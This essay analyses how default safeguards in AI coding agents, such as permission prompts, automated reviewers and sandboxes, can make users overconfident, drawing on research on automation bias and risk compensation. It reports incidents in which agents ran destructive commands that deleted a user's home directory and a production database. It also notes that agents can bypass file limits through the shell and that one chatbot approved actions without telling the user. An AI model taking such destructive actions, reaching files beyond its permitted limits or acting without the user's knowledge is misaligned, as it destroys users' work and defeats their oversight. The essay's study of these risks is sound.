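# Why strong default safety settings can make users of AI tools overconfident, and how to counter it

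## What the problem is, and the terms needed to discuss it

A default safety setting is a software protection that stays on unless the user changes it. AI tools now ship with several, including a request for approval before the tool acts, a second model that vets its actions, a limit on which files it can reach, and a small-print warning that its answers may be wrong. These settings prevent harm, but they may also lead people to check less, hand over more access and overestimate their safety. Psychologists and engineers studied the same side effect in pilots, control-room operators and drivers long before AI tools existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

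Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's behalf, give the plainest example. A developer asks one to tidy up an old project. Before each command the agent stops and displays it, and the developer presses a key to approve. List the files. Search for a word. Run the tests. After forty or fifty of these, the following line appears:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The developer approves an `rm -rf` command that looks like the earlier requests and seems to delete only three folders of leftover files. The last two characters of the command stand for the developer's entire home directory, and `rm -rf` deletes everything it can reach without a confirmation prompt.

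The command in the scene above is real. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, recorded that Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, ran it in December 2025 and deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison does not say whether the user approved it at a prompt, so the scene is a composite. The tedium is also real. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes a software release during which Claude Code requested permission, for the fourteenth time, to run a command that only reads logs. Leaving the prompts on does not guarantee safety either. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, describes a report from October 2025 in which Claude Code wiped every file a developer owned on a Linux system, although the developer had not switched the prompts off.

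Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described a messier loss in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code on a new laptop to set up servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what it has created. The record was still on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of everything. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and it started removing them one by one. Then it unpacked an archive containing the live system's record into the same folder and suggested a single `terraform destroy` to finish the job. Grigorev agreed, not having noticed that the record had changed. The command erased a production database that held years of course data (Fortune, 2026). He had turned off the per-command prompts and gave his consent in conversation, so he wasn't clicking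 through prompts, but as in the composite scene, a run of small, harmless steps preceded the large one.

### What protects the user by default

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software to call and execute external tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The model receives a description of the available tools and writes a request to use one, called a tool call. A program called the harness executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in one session, and on a local machine it runs with the user's own privileges. Many of the protections are in the harness, between the model's output and the user's files.

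A permission prompt is a request that the user approve an agent's next action before it runs. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex shows one when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. Prompts were also the default in Claude Code until August 2026.

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made its reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most non-enterprise plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI released for Codex in April. OpenAI's reviewer was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June.

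A sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which typically confines commands to the current project and keeps network access off.

A refusal is the model declining to do something, and a content filter is a separate check that blocks certain material in requests or outputs. When Michael and Roesner told ChatGPT to send an email whose text imitated a common attack, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks.

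Disclaimers are the standing notices in chat products that the system can make mistakes and that users should check anything important. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists them among the ways the work of oversight falls to users.

No two products combine these in quite the same way. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding agents before Anthropic's August change:

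| Tool | Writing to project files | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | prompt first | prompt first | optional |
| Codex | no prompt | prompt to read, no writing | on, with a way out |
| OpenCode | no prompt | prompt first | none |
| Gemini CLI | prompt first | no access | optional |
| Cursor | no prompt | no prompt | on, with a way out |
| VS Code Copilot | prompt first | no access | optional |

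The "way out" is an offer to rerun a command without the sandbox if it fails inside. The rules on files apply only to each tool's built-in functions for reading and writing. Each tool checks the commands that the agent types into the shell, the text interface to the operating system, against a separate list of patterns. The number of default rules in this list ranged from none in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. An agent blocked from reading a file through the built-in function can sometimes read it through the shell.

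Some of these protections are visible controls, which the user can see, such as a prompt, a warning, a badge or the name of a mode. OpenAI, for instance, labels network access "Elevated Risk" in its Codex documentation. A visible control can give users the wrong impression of how the tool behaves. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. In one test, the chatbot created an email draft this way.

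Prompts and disclaimers also differ from sandboxes in that they stop nothing unless a person acts on them. That person is supposed to supervise the tool while also finishing a task, a double role central to Mitchell and colleagues' argument. The EU AI Act similarly requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and expects overseers to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on these systems.

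### Terms for what can go wrong

Overconfidence usually means too much faith in one's own answers or skill, as when somebody is 95% sure but right 70% of the time. Overconfidence in a protection means believing that it covers more, or fails less often, than it does. Grigorev's story has both kinds. When the database vanished, he stayed calm because he knew that a backup ran every night at two. He was overconfident in that protection, because he didn't know that his cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, deletes those backups along with the database. (Amazon had kept a copy he couldn't see, and took a day to restore it.) He diagnosed the other kind himself: "My remaining problem is overconfidence in my Terraform skills". He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but that knowledge didn't help him with the backups.

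Coverage and failure rate are also distinct. A sandbox might never let an agent out of the project folder, but the agent could still delete everything in that folder, so a user who thinks the project itself is safe has misjudged the sandbox's coverage. Trusting an automated reviewer to catch everything is a mistake about failure rate, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Residual risk is the risk that remains when all protections work as designed.

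Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events that need a response. A system that seldom fails can erode it, because after forty sensible commands the developer stops expecting a bad one. The result is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Alert fatigue, by contrast, develops when a system interrupts too often, and people respond less to warnings after many that were false or unimportant. Approval fatigue is alert fatigue applied to permission requests, when people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as a reason for building an automated reviewer.

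The developer in the composite scene may be both complacent about the agent and tired of the prompts. The distinction matters because cutting the number of prompts should relieve the fatigue but does not reduce complacency. It could even increase complacency, since the developer would have fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

Automation bias means following an automated aid when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a developer might doubt a command but drop the doubt because the reviewer passed it. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected, and it need not involve any lapse of attention. A developer might read every line as carefully as before but now let the agent work on the live database instead of a test copy.

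All of these are errors because they depart from calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a system is for the task at hand. Calibrated trust can mean checking very little. For example, someone who approves a command to list files without checking it risks almost nothing.

The catch rate is the share of dangerous events that a person or a control stops. A low catch rate does not prove carelessness, because a user can read every word of an approval prompt and still miss the danger. Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the more general point that the information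 a person needs to judge an action may lie outside it.

### Three claims, and what could support them

Worries about default safety settings tend to run three claims together:

1. Users check little.
2. A protection caused them to check less than they otherwise would.
3. The harm from that lost checking exceeds the harm that the protection prevents.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it and doesn't follow from it. People who approve prompts without reading them may never have read such prompts, with or without a protection. And a user who stops reading because an automated reviewer is on can still be safer overall, if the reviewer blocks more harmful actions than the user ever did.

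Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence of causation. A researcher randomly assigns people to a more reliable automated system, a less reliable one, or none, and counts how often each group checks for errors. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference. These experiments provide much less evidence about the balance of harm, because the sessions are short and little is at stake.

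Experiments with AI tools can provide equally strong evidence of causation if they make the right comparison. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They worked in an environment built for the study, where approving the prompt did no harm. Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that every participant had the same experience. This design measures how often people catch a dangerous command, or the catch rate. Testing whether earlier prompts wear people down requires comparing early swaps with late ones, and testing whether prompts themselves make people careless requires a group that works without them.

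Usage records cover real work on a scale that no experiment can match, but it is easy to infer too much from them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would approve about as many if the agent almost never proposed anything dangerous. Records are more informative about causes when a default changes on a known date, as Claude Code's did in August 2026. That comparison is still imperfect, because users who had chosen their own setting kept it, so they differ from those who moved to the new default in other ways too.

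Road-safety data come closest to a direct test of whether the harm from overconfidence exceeds the benefit of the protection. They cover crashes and injuries after a protection such as antilock brakes is introduced, so the totals already include the effects of any change in how people drive. But the results may not carry over to AI tools, because the settings are so different. A driver who makes a mistake may be hurt within seconds, while a developer who approves a bad command may not find out for days.

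Overconfidence in a protection is a belief, so surveys and interviews are the natural way to study it. They are less reliable for learning how people behave. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They warn that self-reports probably understate how many have become less careful.

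Incident reports, such as Grigorev's, are another kind of evidence. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, excluding those in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Such a collection can show that a failure happens, and often how. But people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often harm occurs, with or without prompts.

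## Theory: why protection can reduce care, and when the loss outweighs the gain

Economists, psychologists and engineers have proposed several reasons why a protection might make people less careful. Some apply only to users who overestimate the protection, but others would apply even to users who understood it perfectly. The choice of remedy depends on which reason applies, because explaining a sandbox better won't change the behaviour of someone who already understands it.

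### Risk compensation and risk homeostasis

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the first American car-safety rules, which required seat belts, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, among other things (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). He argued that drivers want a quick trip as well as a safe one, so they drive faster when a car protects them better, because speed is then less dangerous to them. In Keeler's (1993) restatement of the argument, in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, drivers give up some of the added safety for a shorter trip.

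The argument implies that a safety device will protect people less than engineers expect, but not how much less. Keeler notes that on Peltzman's reasoning total deaths could even rise. This is possible partly because the device can benefit some people while adding risk for others. A seat belt, for example, does nothing for a pedestrian in front of a faster car. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman concluded that extra deaths outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

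Peltzman no longer defends his study's numbers. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the mechanism, and says his critics dispute its size rather than its existence. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting on the roads, but the direct benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

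Protection can reduce care even when users understand it correctly. A developer might read the documentation for a sandbox, understand exactly what it covers, and give the agent twice as much work because the sandbox is there. This is risk compensation, and the extra work may be worth the extra risk. It becomes overconfidence only if the developer has misjudged the sandbox.

The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans doubts that people make such trades. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he points out that people leaving work wait for slow lifts and amble to their cars. He finds it implausible that, once driving, they weigh a few seconds against a risk of death. He thinks drivers respond to changes they can feel while driving, such as better brakes, which they use to drive faster or relax. He knows of no invisible safety change, such as reinforced doors, that produced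 a measurable response. He also sees little response to devices like seat belts, which are visible but matter only in a crash.

If the same holds for AI tools, users will respond most to protections that change how the work feels, such as an automated reviewer that spares them forty interruptions an hour, and less to a content filter they never run into.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went much further in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982). He argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, meaning the amount of risk people are willing to accept. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. In Wilde's theory, people compare the risk they perceive with their target and become more or less cautious until the two match. Their behaviour changes the accident rate, which eventually changes how much risk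 they perceive. A safety measure that leaves the target unchanged would therefore lower the accident rate only for a while, just as opening a window cools a heated house only until the thermostat responds.

Wilde's theory therefore predicts that people will eventually cancel the whole benefit of any protection that doesn't change their target level of risk. If cigarettes were half as deadly, smokers would smoke twice as many. Only measures that change the target, such as rewards for accident-free work, would have a lasting effect.

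Few traffic researchers accept the theory that drivers hold their risk constant. Evans compares it to the belief that the earth is flat, because crash rates differ far too much between roads and between decades for it to be true. Hoyes and colleagues point out in *Risk homeostasis theory* that accident statistics can't show whether individuals have a target level of risk. Even a constant accident rate, then, wouldn't have proved the theory.

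Wilde's theory is still useful in allowing for a lasting gap between the risk people accept and the risk they run if they consistently misjudge the danger, just as a faulty thermometer keeps a house at the wrong temperature. A user who always overrates a sandbox would then run more risk than before the sandbox existed. So even under this theory, the most extreme account of compensation, a protection leaves people worse off in the long run only if they misjudge it.

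### False security, and what a default implies

The economist Kip Viscusi studied a case in which people may have been wrong in this way. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Parents could undo the protection by leaving the cap off because it was hard to open, or by keeping the bottle within a child's reach because it was supposedly "child proof". Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, found that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings. Meanwhile, the trend in the rate at which children swallowed painkillers had worsened since 1972. He attributed this pattern to parents becoming less careful with medicines in general, including those the rule didn't cover.

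This spillover goes beyond Peltzman's argument, because a parent who is more casual about an uncapped bottle lacks the protection a cap would provide. For AI tools, the lulling effect predicts carelessness where the protection doesn't reach. Someone used to a well-sandboxed coding agent might give the same freedom to a browser agent with no sandbox, and a study of the coding agent alone would miss the harm.

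The US Consumer Product Safety Commission takes a much more favourable view of the caps. In *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, its staff estimate that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and oral prescription medicines has saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. The estimate allows for changes in consumption and for the general fall in accidental child deaths. It doesn't strictly contradict Viscusi's finding, since he counted poisonings rather than deaths, and for a different set of drugs. Parents may well have become less careful while the caps saved lives overall.

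A default can also encourage a false sense of security through what it implies about the people who chose it. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that people stay with defaults partly because a default reveals what the policymaker thinks. When a policymaker had made everyone a donor unless they objected, participants inferred that the policymaker was probably a donor and thought others should be. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful replication of three of the four experiments with 602 Americans. Its participants also thought a default of not enrolling was closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. By analogy, users may infer more about a company's views from a protection it switches on than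 from one it leaves off.

A user of an AI tool might reason that a default setting must be enough because the company chose it and knows the product best. The experiments support only part of this reasoning. They show that people infer which option a policymaker favours, but not that people infer how well that option works. A company can sincerely recommend an automated reviewer and still expect users to check important changes themselves, so users become overconfident if they assume the recommended reviewer is enough.

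Defaults should also carry less weight when users and companies want different things. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, describe an experiment by Altmann and colleagues in which participants who set defaults for others chose the best one 98% of the time when both sides had the same interests, but only 56% of the time, close to chance, when their interests conflicted. AI companies fall between these cases because they don't want customers to lose files but do want the product to feel fast. A sensible user would therefore treat the default as informative but not decisive.

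A visible protection could also make people more careful. Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt may remind drivers that they could crash. A permission prompt might have a similar effect, at least the first few times.

### Repetition, shared responsibility and the work of monitoring

One likely source of alert fatigue is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) cites research by Sunshine and colleagues on browser warnings about website certificates, the credentials that prove a site's identity. People who repeatedly saw the warnings when there was no real threat in effect learned to ignore them. Habituation can affect even someone who thoroughly distrusts the software. If habituation is the cause, the catch rate should fall as the number of prompts rises, regardless of how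 good the other protections are.

Habituation is easy to confuse with a reasonable judgement. After 500 harmless prompts, a developer has good evidence that most prompts are harmless and may decide to skim them. If an obviously dangerous command then appears, a developer who is skimming deliberately should have some chance of spotting it, while one who presses the key automatically may not take in the text at all.

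Shared responsibility creates a different problem, because two people who check the same work may each leave it to the other. Suppose one person working alone catches 60% of dangerous events. Two such people would catch 84% if their misses were unrelated. But if sharing the work makes each of them catch less than about 37%, the pair does worse than one person alone. An automated reviewer is safer in this respect, because its performance doesn't drop when someone else is also checking. The person working with it might still relax, and how often that happens with AI tools is an empirical question.

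In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that would remain even if people were diligent and had no illusions about the system. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers had automated the routine work and left operators to watch for faults and take over when necessary. She argued that this gives people the work they are least suited to. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

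Taking over is no easier, because skills and knowledge fade when people rarely use them. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time. The fault may also be well advanced, because an automatic controller's corrections can hide a problem until they are no longer enough.

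Bainbridge's most basic objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". If designers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't verify each decision as it happens and can, at best, judge whether the results look acceptable.

If her argument is right, people will get worse at monitoring a system as it becomes more reliable, and they will be least prepared for the rare failures that remain. For the same reason, she thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies persisted.

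Coding agents fit her description closely. A developer who has let an agent write most of a project for six months knows the code less well than one who wrote it. When the agent proposes an unusual command, that developer is less able to judge it, however carefully they read it.

### When checking less is the right choice

All of this might suggest that people should simply check more. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. Effort is a cost, and a precaution is worthwhile only if

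cost of the precaution < Δp × H

where Δp is how much it reduces the chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. The average loss is then six minutes per user per year, so a daily precaution has to take less than a second, or 0.98 seconds by Herley's calculation, even if it prevents every attack.

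Following real advice often took far longer. Herley put the average loss to phishing at 2.22 minutes per user a year, using an estimate that phishing claimed 0.37% of users annually and again assuming ten hours of recovery. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times that loss, so users who did it would lose time overall even if it protected them completely.

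He thinks security experts miss this because they describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. At the phishing rate he used, the harm to a victim is 270 times the harm to an average user. Experts also tend to treat users' time as if it had no value. Each piece of advice may be reasonable by itself, but the advice as a whole requires more attention than anyone has.

The same calculation works for permission prompts. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, careful reading adds five seconds per prompt and catches 60% of dangerous commands, and the damage from a dangerous command takes ten hours to repair. Reading then saves an average of 2.2 seconds of repair time per prompt, so it isn't worth the five seconds it takes. If the repair takes 100 hours, reading saves 21.6 seconds and is clearly worthwhile.

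Not checking can therefore be a mistake simply because the stakes are high. Herley's examples involved a few hours of cleaning up, and banks generally refunded stolen money. An agent with access to a live database can destroy years of work, as Grigorev discovered. The loss may also fall on customers or colleagues, so a choice that is rational for the developer can be bad overall. The average risk per command can also be misleading, because a few commands carry most of the danger. A developer who skips the file listings but reads any command that deletes data is applying Herley's rule well, unlike one who approves everything.

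Taking less care is also a mistake if the user misjudges the probability of harm, and experience is a poor guide to rare events. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a developer who runs 2,000 commands has an 82% chance of never seeing a dangerous one, and could easily conclude that the agent is harmless.

Overconfidence in a protection produces the same error. Suppose the agent proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 times and an automated reviewer blocks 90% of these, so one command in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. With 100 hours at stake, reading is worth 21.6 seconds per command. A user who reasons correctly but wrongly believes that the reviewer blocks 99% will value reading at only 2.2 seconds per command and stop doing it.

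### The break-even point

Four quantities determine whether a user who checks less is still safer with the protection than without it:

- h₀ is the person's catch rate without the control.
- a is the control's own catch rate.
- h₁ is the person's catch rate on what the control misses.
- k is the growth in exposure, meaning the number of dangerous events that arise with the control divided by the number that would have arisen without it.

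Without the control, a share 1 − h₀ of dangerous events gets through. With it, an event has to get past the control and then past the person, and there are k times as many events. The control still reduces harm when

k(1 − a)(1 − h₁) < 1 − h₀

The first case is a user who becomes careless but doesn't give the tool any more to do, so k = 1. At worst, the user catches nothing, so h₁ = 0 and everything the control misses gets through, a share of 1 − a. This is more than the share that got through before the control, 1 − h₀, only if a < h₀. So inattention alone can make a control backfire only when the control catches less of the danger than the user used to.

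Even if a control makes people less careful, it may not backfire. If a person used to catch 60% of problems and the control catches 50%, the combination is worse than the person alone only if the person now catches less than 20% of the problems the control misses.

The next example combines a better control with a very inattentive user. Without the control, the user caught 60% of dangerous events (h₀ = 0.6). The control catches 90% (a = 0.9), and the user now catches only 5% of the events it misses (h₁ = 0.05). The share that gets through falls from 0.40 to 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Exposure would have to grow to about 4.2 times its original level to cancel the gain.

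The result depends heavily on the quality of the control. With the same person, the figures are:

| Control's catch rate (a) | Share that gets through | Growth in exposure that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.475 | none needed: already worse than 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.285 | 1.4 times |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 4.2 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 42 times |

Inattention still increases harm. Had the person kept catching 60% of what reached them, only 0.04 would have got through instead of 0.095, and exposure could have grown tenfold before the gain disappeared. But the harm from inattention is limited. In this example, a person who catches nothing lets through 2.5 times as much harm as one who pays full attention. Exposure has no such limit. A developer who once watched a single agent can leave five running overnight, and if the danger grows in proportion, that is enough to take the total past the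 break-even point. Wider delegation may therefore matter more than inattention, especially when the control is good enough that people feel free to delegate.

Only growth that the control causes should count in k. If the developer would have run five agents anyway, the control is still a clear improvement. Five agents also presumably do more work than one. In the example, harm per task falls by 76% even when total harm rises, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how valuable the extra work is.

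Evans uses a similar formula for traffic. He multiplies the improvement engineers expect if behaviour doesn't change by 1 + f, where f measures how users respond. If f is 0, the full benefit arrives. If f is −1, the users' response cancels the benefit, and below −1 the measure increases harm. In the example above, engineers would expect harm to fall by 90%, but with k = 1 it falls by 76%, so f is about −0.15. If exposure also doubles, f is about −0.42. Under Wilde's theory, f is always −1 in the long run.

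The break-even formula suits sandboxes and automated reviewers, which can stop an action by themselves. The value of a permission prompt depends instead on whether people catch more with prompts than without them.

The formula also treats all dangerous events as equally bad. If the 10% that the control misses are five times as harmful as the average event, the control prevents only half the potential harm. The user is then worse off than before, as in the top row of the table. Delegating work on a live system can also make dangerous events more harmful.

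Failures of the control and the person may be correlated. Events that a control misses may also be hard for people to spot, so h₁ can be low even when the person is paying full attention. A control's failures can also cluster in time. A reviewer that misses one dangerous command in ten at random has the same average catch rate as one that works perfectly for nine days and fails completely on the tenth. With the second reviewer, a user who catches 5% of dangerous commands is almost unprotected for the whole tenth day.

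Finally, h₀ may not stay at 0.6. If Bainbridge is right about fading skills, someone who has relied on a control for years can't return to their old catch rate by switching it off. If their unaided catch rate had fallen to 5%, 95% of dangerous events would get through when the control failed, compared with 40% before anyone installed it.

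## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automated systems

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people catch what an automated system misses.

### When an aid stays silent

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on a simple flight simulator. According to Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

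The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups saw the same events on the same instruments, so the difference is good evidence that the aid caused people to check less. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though their instruments contradicted it.

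Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
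| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The two figures for wrong instructions follow from the others by subtraction. On the silent events, Skitka counted any response as a catch, even a wrong one.)

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. It would have done more harm than good only if a mistake on the events it got wrong were more than 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. All mistakes counted equally in the simulator, but some mistakes with a coding agent are much worse than others. A reviewer that handled every file listing correctly but missed one deleted database could easily do more harm than good.

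The balance of benefit and harm was more favourable in a medical trial. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Help from an AI system raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, a gain of about nine percentage points. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, equivalent to less than two percentage points of accuracy, to automation bias.

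Skitka's students thought, on average, that their aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So they checked too little even though they underestimated the aid, and correcting their beliefs about its failure rate would have meant telling them it was better than they thought. Students tended to make more errors if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. They tended to make fewer if they thought it gave wrong instructions more often, but this correlation is hard to interpret because people who check more also discover more of an aid's mistakes.

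In a further experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 144 students and tried several ways of getting them to check it. Some worked alone and others in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six silent events, and pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If two people each missed events at that rate, and their misses were unrelated, they would together have missed only about 0.6. (The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the pair had less than twice the attention to give.)

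Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every instruction that some students received, much as chat products remind users to check important answers. This had no measurable effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify each instruction. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many silent events.

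### Steady reliability and competing tasks

People also check less when a system's reliability never changes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. They also had to catch the engine faults that the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated every ten minutes between roughly 56% and 88% for others. Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

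Companies try to make their protections consistent, but on this evidence consistency also makes users less watchful. When an automated reviewer has behaved the same way all month, its user has little reason to keep checking its work. Making the reviewer erratic on purpose would not be a sensible fix, because every extra failure is itself a danger.

When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel management tasks and left participants only the engines to monitor, participants caught nearly all the failures, and the system's reliability made no difference. It seems more likely that the other tasks had taken their attention than that people simply stop monitoring a machine once they trust it. The result is also hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's claim that people can't watch a display where little happens for much more than half an hour, though the engines in this experiment failed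 far more often than the equipment she had in mind.

A developer who only watches an agent is therefore in a much better position to notice its mistakes than one who answers email while it runs, but most people use an agent so that they can do something else.

### Rare targets

A protection that removes most threats makes the remaining ones rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

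This is a large loss of attention, but the drop in threats outweighs it. Suppose a filter cuts the number of dangerous bags in every 10,000 from 5,000 to 100. At Wolfe's miss rates, the number the screener misses falls from 350 to 30.

The misses may come from answering too quickly rather than from failing to see the target. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically significant. People had often noticed the tool, but only after answering "no".

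Participants in the experiment could correct their mistake with a keystroke, but a developer who notices the `~/` a second after approving a prompt has already lost the files. The result may not extend to harder searches. In *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used images closer to real baggage scans, and people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

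Feedback may also affect how often people miss rare targets. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found that 106 people who learned after each answer whether they were right missed targets more often when targets were rare, but found no reliable effect among 98 people who did not get this feedback. Fleck and Mitroff found the effect without giving feedback, so the role of feedback remains unclear.

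The effect occurs among professionals doing real work. HealthManagement's *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but the first involved real patients and very high stakes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

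The frequency of each kind of threat matters, as well as the overall number. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer who has learned to look for `rm -rf` could likewise miss an unfamiliar command that does the same damage.

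Sawyer and Hancock (2018) applied the idea to email in *Hacking the Human*. Participants handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages carried an attack, depending on the group. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. Sawyer and Hancock called the implication a paradox: people become worse at catching the attacks a filter misses as the filter improves.

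There is little evidence that people miss more phishing emails when such emails are rare. According to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), the original experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students. If the groups were equal in size, the result for the 1% group rests on about 33 attacks, three for each of 11 people. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to reproduce the finding with real emails and more of them, and found no significant difference in miss rates between groups that saw 1%, 3%, 5% and 20% phishing. Rarity might still affect email users, but the evidence for this currently comes more from studies of baggage and X-rays than from studies of email.

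### Visible controls that change behaviour

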